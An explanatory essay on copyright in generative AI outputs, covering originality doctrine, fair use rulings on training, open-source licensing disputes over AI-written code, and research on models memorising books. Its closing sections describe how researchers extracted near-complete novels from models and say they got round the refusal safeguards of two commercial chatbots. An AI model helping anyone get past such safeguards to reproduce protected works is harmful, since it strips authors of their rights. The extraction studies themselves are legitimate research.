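# Whether machine-learning outputs can attract copyright when human input is distant from the final work

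## What copyright protects, and where people enter a machine-made work

Copyright gives the author of a creative work, such as a novel, photograph, song or computer program, the exclusive right to decide for a limited time who may copy the work, sell copies of it or adapt it. Generative artificial intelligence is software that returns text, images, sound or code in response to a request, usually a short written description called a prompt. Developers train these systems on very large collections of existing works, many of them under copyright. An output is what the system returns, before anyone edits it.

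People often confuse the question of whether an output copies somebody's earlier work with the question of whether anybody owns copyright in the output itself. Both are difficult because everyone involved is at some distance from the output. The photographers whose pictures were used for training never saw it, the engineers who built the system did not choose the output's subject, and the person who typed the prompt did not draw it. Some commentators argue that this distance makes an output a new, original work. Critics see the argument as a way to strip out other people's authorship, and say that industry lobbying keeps it alive. Much of the disagreement is about the word "original", which has a narrower meaning in copyright law than in ordinary speech.

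### Expression and ideas

U.S. copyright law, in Title 17 of the U.S. Code, protects "original works of authorship" fixed in a tangible medium such as paper, film or a computer disk. A work is fixed when it is recorded in a form stable enough for people to perceive it for more than a passing moment, so a saved image file qualifies but an improvised tune that nobody records does not.

Copyright covers expression, meaning the particular words, lines, sounds or code of a work. Congress expressly excluded ideas, procedures, processes, systems, methods of operation, concepts, principles and discoveries. A painter who shows a lighthouse in a storm can stop others from copying her canvas but not from painting their own lighthouses in storms. Facts and general styles are also free to use. In a dispute over President Ford's memoirs, the U.S. Supreme Court held that others could repeat the historical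 facts in the book but could not copy Ford's subjective descriptions of public figures. In software, the programmer's written code is expression, while the method it carries out is free for others to use.

The distinction between ideas and expression settles many questions about generative systems before authorship comes up. An output may imitate a living illustrator's general style without taking anything that copyright protects, but it does take protected expression if it reproduces the composition and linework of one of her drawings.

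### What "original" requires

The leading American account of originality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Feist Publications, Inc. v. Rural Telephone Service Co., Inc.* (1991). Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, published an alphabetical list of its subscribers with their towns and numbers. Feist wanted those listings for a larger directory covering 11 telephone areas, and took them after Rural refused a licence. Of the 46,878 listings in Feist's book, 1,309 matched Rural's exactly, including four fictitious subscribers whom Rural had planted to catch copyists. The Court ruled for Feist despite the copying because nothing Feist took was original to Rural.

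Under the Court's definition, a work is original if its author created it independently, rather than copying it from other works, and it has at least a minimal degree of creativity. The Court set the creativity requirement very low and expected the vast majority of works to meet it. Rural's list failed because it gave facts (names, towns and telephone numbers) in alphabetical order, which is what everyone expects of a directory. The work of compiling the list did not help Rural, because the Court rejected the "sweat of the brow" theory, under which some lower courts had treated copyright as a reward for the effort of gathering information.

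A work can be original in this sense without being novel. The Court gave the example of two poets who, unaware of each other, write identical poems. Neither poem is novel, yet both are original and each poet has a copyright. The committee report on the 1976 statute likewise states that originality does not require novelty, ingenuity or aesthetic merit.

Originality ties a work to a person. Drawing on a nineteenth-century decision about photography, the Court described an author as the originator or maker of a thing. Facts have no author in this sense. A census taker finds and records a town's population but does not create it. Someone who selects and arranges facts creatively can hold copyright in the selection and arrangement, but later compilers remain free to use the facts. The Court called this protection "thin".

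### Whether a copyright exists, and whether someone has infringed one

"Subsistence" is the legal term for whether copyright exists in a work. Infringement occurs when somebody copies protected expression from an earlier work without permission. The U.S. Supreme Court said in the directory case that a claimant must prove infringement by showing ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work.

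Whether a work has copyright and whether it infringes someone else's are separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. Each of the two poets has a copyright and neither infringes the other's. Rural's list of subscribers had no copyright, and nobody suggested that Rural had copied it from someone else. A novelist who copies one chapter from a rival infringes the rival's copyright but still has a copyright in the chapters she wrote herself. An unlicensed translation of a modern novel infringes throughout, and the translator gains no copyright in any of it.

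The translator's position follows from the rules on derivative works. The U.S. Code defines a derivative work as one based on one or more earlier works, such as a translation, musical arrangement, film version or abridgment. The definition also includes any other form in which someone recasts, transforms or adapts the earlier work. The copyright in a derivative work covers only the material that its own author added, and leaves the rights in the earlier work as they were. Copyright does not protect any part of the new work that uses protected earlier material unlawfully.

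Transformation is part of the definition of a derivative work, so showing that a system transformed its sources does not prove that its output is new or free of them, although people sometimes treat it as proof. Infringement depends on whether protected expression from those sources remains in the output. If none remains, the output does not infringe, but that alone does not give anyone copyright in it.

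### One image, from the training works to the edited file

*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) describes the making of an output as a supply chain with eight stages: creative works, data, training datasets, the first training of a model, fine-tuning, deployment, generation and alignment. The published version includes a picture they made by typing "a weasel on the first day of high school" into Midjourney, a commercial image generator. Several of the eight stages take place before anyone types a request for such a picture.

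A machine-made image begins with people making pictures, mostly with no thought of machine learning. A wildlife photographer chooses the light and the moment, and an illustrator decides how a nervous schoolchild stands. All the expression at this stage is theirs. Developers then gather digital copies of such pictures, pair them with captions and filter the collection. People write some of the captions and software generates others. The company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion told the U.S. Copyright Office, the federal agency that registers copyrights, that it had used a filtered subset of two billion image and caption pairs. Researchers at Cornell trained a comparable model, CommonCanvas, on about 70 million images that their makers had released under Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a work on stated terms. Whoever assembles the dataset therefore decides whose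 work is used and on what terms.

Training turns this collection into a model. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025), a report on training, explains how with a simple function, *ax* + *b*. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 5, an input of 10 gives 25. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 7, the same input gives 47. A neural network is a much larger function of this sort, and its weights are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Modern networks have billions of weights. These start out as random numbers, so the network returns nothing meaningful before training.

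Many image generators are diffusion models, which developers train by a procedure of spoiling pictures and repairing them:

1. The training program takes a picture from the dataset and adds random noise to it, like static on a television screen.
2. The network receives the noisy picture and the caption, and returns an estimate of the noise.
3. The program compares the estimate with the noise that it actually added.
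4. It adjusts the weights by small amounts, in the direction that would have made the estimate better, and moves on to other pictures.

After enough repetitions, the network can start from pure noise and a caption and remove noise until a picture is left, and it can produce pictures that were in no dataset. Engineers choose the network's structure, the data and the training procedure, but nobody sets the weights by hand.

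People make more choices before the public sees the system. A developer, not necessarily the company that first trained the model, can fine-tune it by training it further on a narrower collection. Staff rate sample outputs, and the developer adjusts the model towards the results they prefer, a process called alignment. A company then deploys the model inside a product with a text box, default settings and limits on what users may request. Those defaults can give thousands of pictures a recognisable look that users never asked for.

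The user enters only at this stage, by writing a prompt. A prompt usually states a subject, such as a weasel, and may add a style, a mood or a technique. Some products rewrite the prompt before the model receives it. ChatGPT, for instance, automatically expands a user's request before sending it to the image model DALL·E 3, so the model can receive details that the user never wrote.

Chance affects what a generator produces. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's January 2025 report *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2*, Midjourney uses a number called a seed to produce a field of visual noise, and builds its first pictures from that noise. Unless the user sets the seed, the system picks one at random, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time. With the same seed and prompt, the pictures are nearly identical. Text generators also rely on chance. The model assigns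 a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word, and many systems then draw at random from the likeliest.

If the prompt doesn't specify the colour of the corridor or the expression on the weasel's face, no person decides them the way a painter would. They result from the weights, the prompt and the noise together. Even a detailed prompt doesn't guarantee the result, since outputs can omit things the user specified and add others.

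After the system generates pictures, the user rejects most of them, rewords the prompt, and perhaps repaints the background or sets a picture into a comic strip with her own text. Fenwick and Jurcys (2023), in *Originality and the Future of Copyright in an Age of Generative AI*, describe the user's side as conception, prompting, generation, refining and deployment. Their example is the French DJ David Guetta, who asked one service for a verse in the style of the rapper Eminem, used another to recreate Eminem's voice, and put the result to music at a concert. They argue that no work is purely AI-generated, because somebody always has to prompt, refine and approve. They are right that a person is always involved, at least with systems of this kind, but copyright depends on whether that person supplied expression or only an idea.

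Human input can conveniently be divided at the point where the user becomes involved. Upstream input is what people contributed before then, through the works in the training data and the choices of the model's developers. Downstream input is what the user supplies, including prompts, reference images, settings, the choice among results, editing and arrangement. Infringement complaints mostly concern whose upstream expression has ended up in the output. A user's claim to own the output rests on downstream input. The division is not perfect, because a developer who claimed copyright in outputs would be relying on upstream choices, and a user who uploads somebody else's drawing as a reference image brings in another person's expression downstream.

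### What "distant" and "opaque" mean

Human input can be distant from an output in several senses, and the legal consequences differ. There may be many steps between the two, but that alone changes little, because a film based on a play that was based on a novel can still carry the novelist's expression.

Human input may also be distant from the final work because so many people contributed. If each of two billion training pictures had an equal share in a model, a photographer who took one of them would have a share of 0.00000005 per cent. In practice the shares are not equal, and a model can sometimes reproduce a particular training work from its weights, which researchers call memorisation. The average share is therefore a poor guide to how much a photographer contributed to any one output.

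If distance means lack of control, it describes the user more than the photographer. The person who types the prompt is only one step away from the picture but may have decided very little of what is in it. That affects whether the user is an author, but not whether the picture copies someone's work.

Sometimes "distant" means that nobody can trace an output back to particular works. A photographer who cannot show which pictures influenced an output may have trouble proving that it copied hers, but that does not make the user, the developer or the machine the author of the output.

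The opacity of trained models helps to explain the missing link. Each round of training slightly changes the weights, and the effect of any one weight depends on the others. A person can read every number in the file without learning why the weasel has a blue rucksack. In its Part 2 report, the U.S. Copyright Office noted that some observers describe AI as a "black box" and that even expert researchers had limited ability to understand or predict how specific models behave. It added that uncertainty about how a prompt will affect an output may be inherent in such complex systems.

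Some opacity exists simply because companies withhold information. Lee and colleagues point out that developers often publish a model's weights without information about its training data, and that others publish neither. A developer could remove the opacity about training data by releasing a list of it. Opacity is also different from randomness. One prompt gives many pictures because generation starts from random noise, and a user who fixes the seed can remove most of that variation without understanding the weights any better.

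### Two meanings of "original"

The word "original" covers both halves of the directory ruling. It can mean that a work was not copied from anyone, or that an author created it. The difference seldom matters for a poem or a painting, because if it was not copied, a person created it.

A generated picture can be original in the sense that it is not a copy and still not qualify for copyright. If a thorough search of the training data finds nothing resembling a generated picture of a weasel, a photographer who sued over it would probably lose. Copyright in the picture, however, also requires that somebody originated its expression, and under American law that somebody must be human. Searching the training data cannot show whether a human did so.

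The same gap existed before generative AI. Rural compiled its directory from its own subscribers' details, without copying an earlier one. The list was still not original in the legal sense, because no author had created the facts in it and Rural had added nothing creative to them.

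## The argument that passing human work through a large opaque model yields an original work

The argument that distance makes an output a new, original work has no standard text. Scholars, programmers and companies each defend parts of it, and several of them reject other parts. In its strongest form it has five steps:

1. Copyright protects expression and leaves ideas, facts, styles and methods free. Training a model takes only patterns of the free kind, such as how people order words or what a stop sign looks like.
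2. The patterns come from so many works that no output traces back to any one of them.
3. People learn in the same way. A novelist who has read a thousand novels owes their authors nothing when she writes her own.
4. To decide whether a work infringes, courts compare it with the earlier work. They do not ask how the later one came about.
5. An output that does not closely resemble any earlier work is therefore new, and the person who obtained it can own it.

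Everything before the last step is about infringement. Ownership comes in only at the end, and the word "therefore" has a lot to carry.

### Patterns and expression

In *Fair Learning*, the legal scholars Lemley and Casey (2020) observe that people and machines often copy expression when they only want the ideas in it. A developer who trains a system to recognise stop signs needs photographs of stop signs but does not care how each photographer lit or framed the shot. A developer of a text generator wants to know how words follow one another in ordinary conversation. Lemley and Casey conclude that copying for such purposes should generally be lawful. They find the question much harder when a developer trains a system in order to copy expression, such as one that makes a song in the style of the singer Ariana Grande.

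Ben Sobel, then a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, drew the same distinction but doubted that generative systems fall on the lawful side of it. In an interview that De Geyter (2017) published as *The Dilemma Of Fair Use And Expressive Machine Learning*, Sobel agreed that training a face-recognition system uses facts about people's appearance, not the photographer's art. He contrasted this with a Google project that fed thousands of romance novels to a program to make it write more conversationally. In his view, that program used the novelists' prose itself, which copyright protects.

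The way developers train text models supports his doubt. At each step, the training program compares the model's prediction with the word the author wrote next and adjusts the weights to make that word more likely. The procedure does not separate what an author meant from how she put it. Atkinson, who teaches at the University of Texas business school, adds in *Unfair Learning* (2025) that a model cannot memorise only facts, because it cannot distinguish a fact from a protected sentence. *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models* (2026), an article on models trained on scientific papers, also describes training as encoding expressive elements of the works.

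The many small adjustments made during training probably leave the model with something far more general than the text of most works. But researchers have extracted long passages of particular works from some models, so the claim that training takes only patterns is at best true of most works.

### Tracing an output to its sources

There is good evidence that many outputs have no single source. Dai and Gifford (2026), in *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, studied how an image generator's outputs would differ if some of its training data had been missing. Retraining a model for every missing item would be too slow, so they devised a way to remove chosen examples from a model after training. When a model had trained on enough data, they could often remove any one example, or everything by any one creator, without changing a generated sample.

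This weakens a photographer's claim that a particular picture depends on her work. It does not settle whether the picture copies anyone, because a picture can resemble a work without depending on that work's presence in the training data. Suppose thousands of fans have drawn the same cartoon character and a generator reproduces the whole character. Leaving out any one fan's drawings, or even the studio's own, might not change the output, since the remaining drawings show the same design. The output would still copy the studio's character.

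Leaving out one contributor is also very different from leaving out all of them. A model trained on no images of weasels cannot draw one, so wildlife photographers may be indispensable as a group even if no single photographer is. American copyright gives each owner a claim over copying of her own work, but no share in what many authors together made possible. The law professor Matthew Sag relies on this in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), a court submission by a non-party. He argues that individual rights are a poor fit for speculative collective harms. That seems right as a reading of current law, but it leaves open whether legislators should do something for the group.

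### The comparison with human learning

In a blog post, *Machine Learning Consent* (2022), the programmer Jeff Kaufman wrote that his code and essays had been used to train models without anyone asking him. He thought this acceptable because people also learn from one another's work without consent. People may not draw too heavily on any one source, and he would hold machines to the same limit. If he changed only the hero's name in a novel, he would have a derivative work, but he thought he would need nobody's permission to painstakingly reorder its words into an unrelated story.

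In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed, within days of each other, about whether training a model is comparable to teaching children to write. William Alsup, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, thought that authors who objected to training were like someone complaining that schools, by teaching children to write well, would produce a flood of competing books. Vince Chhabria, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, found this a poor analogy because he thought teaching children to write was nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works.

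Atkinson objects that the comparison would excuse too much. If needing huge quantities of material and intending to make something new from it excuse a company that copies millions of books, they should also excuse a student who downloads a few thousand. Hardly anyone would then have to pay for a book again. Sobel had made the same point about music, arguing that he cannot download an infringing copy of an album just because listening to it will make him a better songwriter.

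American courts have refused this excuse to people. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the federal appeals court in New York held that an oil company's scientists could not rely on fair use when they photocopied journal articles for their files, even though they wanted the science. Lemley and Casey describe the defendant as seeking unprotected ideas, and their principle would protect people as well as machines. Atkinson's charge of special treatment therefore does not fully apply to them, though it does apply to anyone who would excuse the AI company and still sue the student. A rule that excused copying for the ideas alone would not make novels free, because most people who download a novel want the novelist's expression.

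People and models also differ in how much text they take in and retain. Atkinson points out that even a devoted reader reads at most a couple of novels a day and forgets most of the details. Developers can train a model on many thousands of books in that time, and the model can sometimes reproduce passages word for word. Congress wrote the 1976 statute with human memory in mind, so a rule that is harmless for human readers may cause harm when applied to models.

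Supporters of the comparison rarely acknowledge that it counts against the user's claim to authorship. When a well-read friend writes a poem at someone's request, the friend is the author, and the person who asked for it is not. If the model takes the friend's place, the model would be the author, which American law does not recognise, and the user would have no claim to the poem.

### The charge of laundering

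Critics often call this argument a form of laundering. Criminals launder money by passing it through so many transactions that nobody can show where it came from. These critics say that works go into a model with names and licence terms attached, and the same labour comes out without them.

Atkinson uses the phrase "data laundering" more narrowly. He worries that universities and non-profit bodies will copy works under the lenient treatment given to research, then release datasets and models that companies use for profit. He proposes making such releases non-commercial and checking who downloads them. But his wider argument also supports the broader charge. He says that even if an output looks nothing like any particular input, the developer's use of that input is not thereby fair. He cites Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the U.S. Copyright Office, who reasons that if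 a model can produce recognisable variations on an artist's work, its developer presumably trained it on that work, which would make a lawful-looking output evidence of an earlier unlawful copy.

Defenders reply that nothing is laundered unless someone's protected expression reaches a new audience. Sag traces this idea through two decades of cases about search engines, plagiarism checkers and Google's scanning of library books. The operators copied whole works but kept the copies inside their systems, and judges mostly held the copying fair. He considers the claim that models "absorb" expressive value too vague to change the outcome, and would judge a model by what it outputs under realistic conditions. Kaufman accepts that a generator can plagiarize. For example, GitHub's coding assistant Copilot would complete a well-known square-root routine verbatim. He thinks developers can largely solve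 this by checking outputs against inputs.

The word "laundering" fits when an output still contains somebody's protected expression and the model has hidden where it came from. When an output takes only a style or technique, calling it laundering wrongly implies that the artist had a right in the style. Critics have a stronger case against the copies made for training, because developers copied complete works.

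### What US courts have decided about training

The claim that courts compare works and ignore how they came about is wrong in two respects. When two poets write identical poems, comparing them cannot show whether either poet copied the other, so a court has to look at how each poem was written. Sobel observed that machine learning could make this easier than it is with people, since a developer could list every work a model was trained on. Comparing works also misses the copies that developers make before any output exists. Lemley and Casey concede that copying inside a system can infringe even if none of the work appears in the final output.

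Developers therefore rely on fair use, a defence in American law that excuses some unlicensed copying. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original. They are more favourable to a "transformative" use, which broadly means one that serves a different purpose or adds something new.

The developers won the main point in the two San Francisco cases, which Sag summarises as holding, without a trial, that using copyrighted books to train a large language model was highly transformative and fair. Both judges limited their rulings to the evidence before them, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* emphasises. Chhabria faulted the plaintiffs for offering too little evidence that generated books would crowd out their own. Alsup considered training separately from the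 central library of pirated books kept by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and he did not excuse the library. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the court approved the settlement in July 2026, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. No appeals court will now review Alsup's reasoning in that case.

On 29 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, the Third Circuit, upheld a copyright ruling against Ross Intelligence, a legal-research start-up. Ross's rival Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of judicial opinions to which its editors add headnotes, short statements of the points of law in each case. Ross hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each setting out a legal question with four to six passages from judicial opinions, graded from great to irrelevant. The drafters used thousands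 of headnotes to frame the questions, and the trial judge found it beyond reasonable dispute that 2,243 of them had been copied. On appeal, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes had the necessary creative spark and that Ross had used them for a very similar purpose in order to compete directly.

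The case is hard to reconcile with the view that outputs alone matter. Ross's search engine returned only passages from judicial opinions, which are not under copyright. Users never saw the headnotes, but Ross still lost because of what it copied for training.

The decision's reach is less certain because Ross's system was not generative. *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that it was the first ruling by a US appeals court on AI training and fair use. *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* (Law360) noted that the judges made a point of saying the system was not generative, but that copyright lawyers still expect litigants to test the reasoning in generative cases. According to *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court* (Faisal, 2026), the Third Circuit refused on 2 December to rehear the appeal,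 and Ross plans to ask the Supreme Court to take it.

The next important ruling may come from New York, where newspapers and authors are suing OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works and were still waiting for a decision on fair use in early November. Sag filed his brief in that litigation, as did the Copyright Alliance (2026), an association of copyright owners. The Alliance argues that training is not transformative, that a transformative purpose would not decide fair use by itself, and that the two San Francisco rulings are a poor basis for OpenAI's defence.

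None of these courts decided who owns an output. The Third Circuit decided whether the headnotes were original and whether Ross's use of them was fair. In the San Francisco cases, authors sued over their own books, and no user claimed to own a generated text. A fair use ruling for a developer means that the training did not infringe, but it gives nobody a new copyright, just as a critic who fairly quotes four lines of a poem gains no rights in those lines.

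### From an uncopied output to an owned one

Even if the defenders are right so far, and a generated picture of a weasel contains no protected expression from any earlier work, that shows only that the picture, like Rural's telephone directory, is not a copy. American law still requires a human author before anyone can own copyright in it.

The distance argument makes it harder to identify an author of the output. Its defenders say that a photographer whose work was used in training has no tie to the picture because she decided nothing in it, any influence she had passed through weights that nobody can interpret, and the same picture would have appeared without her. All three reasons may apply to the user as well. A user who typed "a weasel on the first day of high school" did not decide on the blue rucksack in the picture. The prompt passed through the same weights, and a stranger who typed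 it with the same seed and settings would have got practically the same picture. The developer is no better placed, because it chose the data and the training procedure but did not choose this picture or know that anyone would ask for it.

A defender can answer that the user has a closer tie to the picture than the photographer, who never heard of it. The user wanted it, asked for it and picked it out from several. That is a fair point, and some users contribute enough through prompting, selection and editing to have a serious claim. But that claim rests on what the user contributed. It would be just as good if the developer had trained the model entirely on nineteenth-century engravings, so the distance from living authors adds nothing to it. The user also doesn't acquire a copyright just because nobody else has one. Rural had no copyright in its telephone listings, even though nobody else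 did.

In 2017, Sobel expected AI to be very good at making works that had not existed before, but he thought it was unresolved whether a program could supply the creativity that originality requires.

The possible results under American law depend on two facts, and the distance argument addresses only one of them.

| Does protected expression from an earlier work remain in the output? | Did a person supply expression of her own? | Result |
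|---|---|---|
| No | No | No infringement and no copyright; anyone may copy it |
| No | Yes | No infringement; copyright in what that person supplied |
| Yes | No | Infringement unless a licence or fair use covers it; no new copyright |
| Yes | Yes | Infringement unless a licence or fair use covers it; copyright at most in her own additions |

Some programmers already work on the assumption that nobody owns unedited output. Warner Losh, who develops the free operating system FreeBSD, wrote on a mailing list in *the BSDs in the AI Age* (2026) that code Claude writes for him probably has no copyright if he leaves it unchanged. He also thinks it almost certainly copies nobody, at least in fields like his where a model has trained on thousands of examples, but he warns that the risk of copying may be higher in fields with fewer examples. Once he reworks the code, his own creative additions are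 protected, as they would be if he had modified something in the public domain. Losh accepts most of the distance argument but concludes that the unedited output is unowned.

### Why a compiler is different

Programmers have long owned files that software produced for them, which can look like a counterexample. A compiler translates source code, which a person writes and can read, into machine code, the instructions that a processor carries out. A modern compiler also reorders and condenses the program, so even its author would struggle to follow the result. Yet copyright covers the machine code, as the Third Circuit held in *Apple v. Franklin* in 1983, after Apple sued a company that had copied its operating system.

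A compiler carries the programmer's expression over by fixed rules, so what the machine code does follows from what the programmer wrote. If the source code is stolen, the compiled program also infringes, however unreadable it is. A long, opaque process therefore does not by itself turn one person's work into a new one.

A prompt usually leaves far more open. Thousands of different programs would satisfy a request for a driver that reads a certain disk format, and the user has not chosen among them. The model fills in the names, structure and order of operations that the prompt never mentioned, and this matters more than randomness, since it happens even when a fixed seed makes the model nearly as repeatable as a compiler. If the user supplies a complete program and asks for a line-by-line translation into another language, the model's task is much closer to a compiler's, and the original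 programmer's expression is likely to remain in the output.

Some older tools fall in between. GNU Bison generates a parser, the part of a program that analyses the structure of text, from a grammar that the user writes. The parser includes a substantial piece of Bison's code. The Free Software Foundation, which owns that code, had to add a special exception to its licence so that users could distribute their parsers on whatever terms they liked. The output contained expression from both the user and the people who made the tool, and there had to be a right to use each contribution. Everybody could see who had contributed which part, which is often not possible with a language model's output.

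### The chardet rewrite

The argument had a practical use in a March 2026 dispute over chardet, a small Python library that guesses which character encoding, such as UTF-8, a text uses. Mark Pilgrim wrote the Python version and released it under the GNU Lesser General Public License (LGPL). Anyone may use LGPL code, but whoever distributes a modified version of the library must keep it under the same licence. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained chardet for more than a decade, released version 7.0 as a complete rewrite made with Claude. He changed the licence to MIT, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice.

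Pilgrim objected publicly that the maintainers had no right to change the licence. He argued that they knew the old code well, so this was not a clean-room rewrite, and that using a code generator gave them no extra rights. In a clean-room rewrite, one team studies the original program and describes what it does, and a second team that has never seen the code writes a new program from the description. Blanchard agreed that he knew the old code, but replied that the clean-room method is a way of ensuring that new code does not derive from old code, and that he could show directly that his did not. He had started in an empty repository, told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code, and run a plagiarism-detection tool that found less than 2 per cent similarity between the new files and their predecessors.

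That is decent evidence against literal copying, and it bears on the first column of the table above. It is less conclusive about structure, and it does not rule out influence through the model, since chardet has been public for years and Anthropic very probably trained Claude on it. Purely functional resemblance should not matter, because anyone may write a program that detects encodings and gives the same answers.

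Even if the rewrite copies nothing, the MIT licence has no effect unless someone holds copyright in the new code, because a licence is permission from a copyright holder. If Claude determined the code and Blanchard only said what he wanted, anyone may use version 7.0 without meeting the licence's one condition. If Blanchard designed the program and substantially rewrote Claude's output, he owns his contribution and the licence covers it. But he also worked on the old code for a decade, so the more he contributed to the new version, the stronger his claim to license it and the more Pilgrim's point about his exposure to the original counts against him.

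### The ext4 driver offered to OpenBSD

The same spring, a contributor offered an ext4 driver to OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers are strict about licences. Ext4 is the standard Linux disk format. ChatGPT and Claude had written the code, and the contributor had reviewed and tested it. The contributor said the work had not involved reading the Linux source, which is under the GNU General Public License (GPL). The GPL is stricter than the LGPL, and OpenBSD does not want GPL code in its core system.

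Theo de Raadt, who founded OpenBSD, objected that nobody could grant the project the rights it needs in AI-written code. OpenBSD needs from every author the right to use, change and redistribute the code. As he understood the law, neither a person who merely directs an AI, nor the AI, nor the company behind it holds copyright in what the AI writes. He also objected that these models blend other people's code.

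Losh's reasoning suggests that if nobody owns the driver, the project needs no grant, because anyone may copy unowned code. He judged the copyright risk of AI-written code to be low for projects with BSD-style licences. Under American law alone he has a good case, provided that the driver really is free of other people's expression. De Raadt's position makes more sense if that is in doubt. If the driver contains parts of the Linux code, someone other than the contributor holds the rights to those parts. The contributor can vouch for what he read but not for what the model trained on, which may well include the Linux kernel, one of the most widely published programs in the world. A project that ships worldwide also has to consider countries whose law might recognise an owner where American law finds none.

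A human contributor to OpenBSD gives a name and a promise that the code is their own, and the project can hold them to it. When a model generates the code, its distance from its sources makes that promise worthless without showing that the code is free of other people's copyrighted material. OpenBSD has still had difficulty keeping such code out. An opinion piece on OSNews complained that AI-generated changes to tmux, a terminal program, had since entered OpenBSD's base system, and that nearly six weeks later the lead developers had not said whether they considered this acceptable.

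## How close model outputs are to the works they were trained on

Nobody in the OpenBSD discussion could say whether the ext4 driver contained parts of Linux. Defenders of the distance argument would call that unlikely, because a model trains on so many works that no single one should leave a recognisable trace. Researchers have tested this mostly with books, because they can compare an output with a book's exact text. Courts in several countries have also had to decide the legal consequences when an output, or the model itself, is close to somebody's work.

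### Dividing the weights by the works

Simple arithmetic supports the distance argument. The weights of the first public versions of Stable Diffusion fit in a file of about 4 gigabytes. If two billion training pictures shared that file equally, each would have 2 bytes, enough to store two letters of the alphabet. A small compressed photograph takes up perhaps 50,000 bytes, so the file could hold at most 80,000 such photographs, or one in every 25,000 of the training pictures.

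The model therefore cannot contain copies of most of the pictures, but it could contain copies of some. If the weights held near-copies of 1,000 pictures at 50,000 bytes each, those would take up 50 megabytes, just over 1 per cent of the file. The average for the other pictures would fall only from 2 bytes to 1.975, so the average cannot show whether the model holds a thousand copies or none.

Some pictures appear in the training data hundreds of times, and training adjusts the weights in the same direction each time. In 2023 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues prompted an early version of Stable Diffusion with the captions of its 350,000 most duplicated training pictures, and recovered about a hundred near-identical copies. The model is now old, but the experiment showed that image generators can memorise training pictures.

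The same calculation works for text. Llama 3.1 70B, a language model whose weights Meta publishes, has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the weights were divided evenly among those tokens, a novel of 100,000 tokens would get about 930 bytes, enough to store roughly one paragraph. Yet researchers have extracted an entire novel from this model.

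### How researchers measure memorisation

In the standard test, a researcher splits 100 consecutive tokens from a book in half, gives the model the first 50 (the prefix), and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50 (the suffix). The result is yes or no, but because generation is partly random, a model may reproduce a passage on one attempt and not on the next.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, therefore calculated how likely the exact continuation was. (Lemley also co-wrote *Fair Learning*, which defends much copying for training.) Multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to the 50 correct tokens gives the probability *p* of the whole suffix:

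*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

If the model gave every correct token a probability of 90 per cent, the whole 50-token suffix would have a probability of only about 0.5 per cent. The researchers counted a passage as memorised when this probability, *p*, was at least 0.1 per cent, or one attempt in a thousand. To reach that threshold, a model must give the correct token a probability of about 87 per cent on average across the suffix. They repeated the calculation every ten characters through each book, which made about 27,000 passages for *The Great Gatsby*. They call the share of a book's text that falls within at least one memorised suffix its coverage.

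They also checked that text a model had never seen scored low. In a novel published after Llama 3.1's training ended, no passage scored even a ten-trillionth of 1 per cent, apart from boilerplate such as the copyright notice. Phi 4, which was not trained on whole copyrighted books, reproduced only often-repeated quotations from the book they tested, such as lines from the King James Bible.

### Books in open-weight models

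Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. They picked 100 at random and chose the rest to include works by authors suing Meta as well as popular and obscure titles. Most models had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6 per cent of passages sampled from the whole collection.

Some books were far from that average. The same model had memorised practically all of George Orwell's *1984* and about 96 per cent of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. For 43 per cent of the Harry Potter book, the model had at least an even chance of producing the exact continuation on a single attempt. By contrast, coverage of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff in *Kadrey v. Meta*, was below 0.4 per cent for every model.

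Models tend to memorise more of famous books because people quote and repost them, but fame isn't the whole explanation. Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of about 49 per cent for Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist*, compared with about 4 and 6 per cent for two models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Developers' training choices evidently make a large difference. The test also misses some memorised text. Llama's coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5 per cent with 50-token prefixes and nearly 80 per cent when the researchers supplied 800 tokens.

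Finally, the researchers tried to recover the entire Harry Potter book from the words "Mr. and Mrs. D". Llama generated 50 tokens at a time by searching for the most likely continuation, and they fed its own text back to it. The only other text they supplied was chapter headings, where the model tended to stop. The result was a near-exact copy of the 304-page novel, scoring 0.992 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They call it an extreme case that does not represent most books.

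### Books in commercial chatbots

Companies that run their own chatbots can train them to refuse requests to reproduce existing works and can filter their output. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial systems in August and September 2025. They supplied the opening of a book, asked for an exact continuation, and then kept asking for more. Two systems complied at once. The researchers first had to get round the safeguards on the other two, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

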